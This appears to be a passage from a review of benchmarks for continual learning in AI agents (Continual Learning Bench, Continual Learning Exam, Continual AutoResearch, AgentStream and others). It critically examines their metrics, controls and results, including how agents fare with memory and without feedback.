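ACE's results also varied with what the agent had to learn. It had the highest total reward of all 12 systems on bug fixing but gained almost nothing on radio monitoring, where an agent mostly needs to remember a list of channels. A playbook of general strategies may be poorly suited to storing such a list.

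### Do agents cling to early mistakes?

The introduction to *Continual Learning Bench* describes a common failure in which agents keep early, incorrect beliefs even after learning that their answers were wrong. That would be close to a self-reinforcing error, but the failures detailed in the paper's appendix are different.

In one, an agent forecasting furniture sales changed its mind too easily. After scoring 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast about 230 a year for five years. When its next score was 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated the same product, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Each score covered 75 forecasts at once, so the agent could not tell from the 0.009 drop alone that the bed frame was the problem.

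In the other example, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups, but the agent had seen those variables in earlier studies. It ignored this useful evidence, decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other study, and gave them all the same estimates. Its reward was 0.005, almost exactly what it would have received by giving every group the study's average.

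The benchmark splits gain into stability and plasticity to measure how well knowledge survives a change. Each sequence consists of variants, and a new variant begins when conditions change, for example when the database migrates. Stability is the gain on the first task of each variant, before the agent has any feedback on the new conditions, and plasticity is the gain on all the other tasks.

stability = (share of tasks that open a variant × average gain on them) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

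plasticity = (share of other tasks × average gain on them) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. Suppose Claude Code gained nothing on database question 1, when it had no experience, and 0.4 on question 21, the first after the migration. These are the two questions out of 40 that open a variant, and their average gain is 0.2. Stability is then 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.795 = 1.3%, and plasticity is the remaining 42.3%.

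Stability on this sequence therefore depends on a single question. Plasticity also includes some retention, because an agent that answers question 30 quickly may be using something it learned before the migration. The published values also need careful reading, because the paper reports a stability of 13.5% for one system on radio monitoring, where three of 90 scans open a variant and the formula allows at most about 4%. That figure must come from a different calculation.

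With those limits, the paper finds the most stability in Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes, and almost none in ACE or in GPT-5.4 with plain context. Stable notes can also hurt performance. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, 340 with the full history, and only 115 with notes. Notes about one opponent, such as that they never fold, may have misled the model when the opponent changed, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

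### Continual Learning Exam: 120 ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is much larger and closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a ladder of five assignments for one job. On one ladder, an engineer's team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the team has missed, measures how one bug distorts a counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments reuse the earlier findings.

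An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed. To pass a level, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the last. The grading agent agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items. If its mistakes were independent, it would misjudge at least one item in about 58% of submissions with 27-item checklists, though many of those mistakes would not change whether the submission passed.

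The benchmark tested 17 combinations of harness and model, each in two full runs. In Trial 1, the agent could submit once per level and learned only whether it had passed. In Trial 2, after a failure, it also learned which checklist category it had failed, and could revise its work and submit again. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best in both, completing 42.2% of levels in Trial 1 and 47.7% in Trial 2. It finished all five levels on 28 of the 120 ladders. The median rise between the trials was 5.3 percentage points.

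That rise doesn't measure learning across tasks, because the second submission is another attempt at the same assignment. An extra attempt can help even an agent that learns nothing. An agent with an independent 50% chance of passing on each attempt would complete 19% of levels with one attempt per level and 46% with two. The observed rise was much smaller, which suggests that most failures were not due to chance and that most agents could not fix them with a hint about the category. Allowing a second submission without the hint would separate the effect of the hint from that of the extra attempt.

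The benchmark also has no run with memory switched off. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of knowledge kept between ladders would require a comparison run that resets the harness before each ladder. Measuring learning within a ladder would be harder because the agent legitimately needs files from earlier levels, so the control would have to keep those files and delete only the agent's notes.

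Without such a control, other patterns in the results are hard to interpret. Among agents that had passed the previous level in Trial 1, the median pass rate rose from 50% at the second level to 75% at the fifth. The agents may have learned as they went, or only the easier ladders may have been left. The same six models completed 28.2% of levels in Trial 2 with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% with OpenClaw, but the two harnesses differ in more than memory.

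### Research agents that start faster but rarely finish better

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does include the missing control. Its agents build machine-learning models for a series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent keeps its session and files between problems, while the control copy starts afresh every time. The problems come from nine families, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits noisy data. In the equation family, most of the equations become simpler after a change of variables that exploits a symmetry. One equation lacks the symmetry, which tests whether an agent checks that the method still applies before reusing it.

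Experience made all five agents faster. Qin and colleagues measure speed by averaging an agent's best score so far over the whole time limit. The gains ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. But the final solutions improved clearly only for Sonnet 4.6, by 7.6 points. The other four agents' final scores changed by less than one point.

The large speed gains come mostly from the start of each problem. With experience, Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Its solutions scored about 73 points, so having one for an extra 9.2 of the 30 minutes adds about 22 points, which is roughly its whole gain. When Qin and colleagues controlled for the timing and quality of the first solution, the gain became negative for all five agents. The agents had learned to reach a working solution sooner, but not to improve it afterwards.

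A further experiment on one family tested written lessons separately from everything else that a continuing session preserves. The agent started each problem in a fresh session with either its own "insight cards" from earlier problems, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. The cards recorded claims with their evidence, scope and conditions for failure, much as Du recommends. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones gave three of four agents a better first solution but slowed their progress overall. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards improved the final result by about the same amount over no cards. Garbled lessons had likewise worked about as well as real ones in ReasoningBank.

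In the logs, agents also sometimes misplaced their trust. Sonnet 4.6 kept working with a weaker type of model because of very specific cards, and other agents applied an earlier lesson about procedure too strongly. Most comparisons use a single pair of runs, so the results for individual agents are less certain than the overall pattern.

### How the sequences compare

Designers also vary how closely the tasks in a sequence are related. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks and presented them in three ways. The agent either kept a separate memory for each benchmark, carried one memory through the benchmarks in turn, or received all 300 tasks in mixed order. They tested five memory designs, including ACE and ReasoningBank, with three models.

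Separate memories gave the largest average gain, 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the mixed order and 0.75 for running one benchmark after another. ACE, which puts its whole playbook in the prompt, gained 2.3 points with separate memories but lost 1.3 in the mixed order. The three designs that retrieve only entries relevant to the current task did best in the mixed order. Evidently, a lesson from one kind of work can hurt performance on another if the harness always shows it to the agent.

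In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues build controlled streams of tasks to test whether agents can combine what they learned on separate tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has agents build a library of skills over 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Later subtasks are harder but offer more chances to reuse skills. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, which mixes different kinds of work and also tests how agents resolve conflicts between old and new knowledge. The paper also presents a memory design that stores facts about the system separately from facts about the user, with a small component that selects which store to consult.

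| Benchmark | Sequence | Feedback to the agent | Control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench* | Six sequences of 12 to 120 tasks with hidden structure | Rewards or outcomes, except on patient survival | Same system, reset for every task | Best system captured 25.4% of the possible gain |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 ladders of five assignments | Pass or fail; in Trial 2, also the failed category | No run without memory | Best system completed 47.7% of levels |
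| Continual AutoResearch, by Qin and colleagues | Nine families of three to five research problems | Results on development data, but no test scores | Same agent, reset; also unrelated cards | Faster starts for all five agents, clearly better results for one |
| AgentStream, by Yan and colleagues | 300 tasks from six benchmarks, separate or combined | Results of actions and the agent's own evaluation | Same model without memory | Average gains of 0.75 to 1.4 points |
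| AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues | Controlled streams in coding, research and reasoning | – | – | Retained experience does not always help |
| *ContinualSkillBench* | Five domains of 100 linked subtasks | – | – | Working in sequence generally helps, but unevenly |
| AgentMemoryBench | Mixed tool use, web, dialogue and simulated physical tasks | – | – | Designs with a single memory struggle with mixed work |

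### Learning when nobody grades the work

Few of these benchmarks can test unsupervised reflection. *Continual Learning Exam* always returns a verdict, even in Trial 1. Continual AutoResearch hides the test scores, but its agents can measure their solutions on development data with known answers. AgentStream comes closer because it withholds all correct answers and grades, but on AppWorld the agent can still see whether its code ran.

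The best test within AgentStream is its sample from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. There, as in ACE's tests on company filings, the agent depends almost entirely on its own judgement. Averaging the published results of Yan and colleagues over all memory designs and orders gives these changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

| Source of the tasks | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
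|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | −5.9 | +0.4 | +3.9 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | +0.1 | +2.6 | −1.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (document research) | −2.3 | +10.4 | +0.3 |
| HLE (expert questions) | +6.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | −1.7 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Tau2 (customer service) | +0.6 | +1.4 | +6.7 |

On HLE, memory lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude in 23 of 30 combinations of design and order, and raised them in three. GPT-5.4 improved in every combination, but its baseline was 2%, or one question out of 50, compared with 52% for Gemini and 38% for Claude. Such a low score may reflect a problem with the setup that memory happened to fix.

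However, the losses are small. Claude's drop of 2.8 points amounts to between one and two questions, and each baseline appears to come from a single run. If a model got one extra question right by luck in that run, all 15 of its comparisons would look two points worse. There is no sign that grading their own answers on HLE helped Gemini or Claude, but the results are too weak to establish that it harmed them.

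Yan and colleagues suggest instead that whether a model benefits depends on how strong it is, because a weak model fails too often to collect useful experience. GPT-5.4 was the weakest model overall and the only one whose average fell. But the AppWorld results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 had the highest baseline there, 44.6%, yet its score fell in all 15 combinations, while Claude started at 41.2% and improved in 14.

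The other useful test is the patient-survival sequence in *Continual Learning Bench*, where the agent never learns how good its estimates were and can judge them only by comparing studies. Each study has a biased sample, such as one with too many healthy volunteers, and an agent that trusts the first study could carry that study's bias into later ones. Seven of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it. GPT-5.4 with its own notes dropped the most, scoring 0.48 out of a possible 3.24, compared with 1.38 without experience.

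Luck in the baseline could explain part of this loss too. GPT-5.4's stateless scores ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 across four systems that should have behaved much alike with nothing carried over. Apart from the missing feedback, the studies are difficult because they use different variables and contain misleading correlations. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context scored similarly with and without experience through all 20 tasks, so it learned little without feedback, but its errors did not visibly grow.
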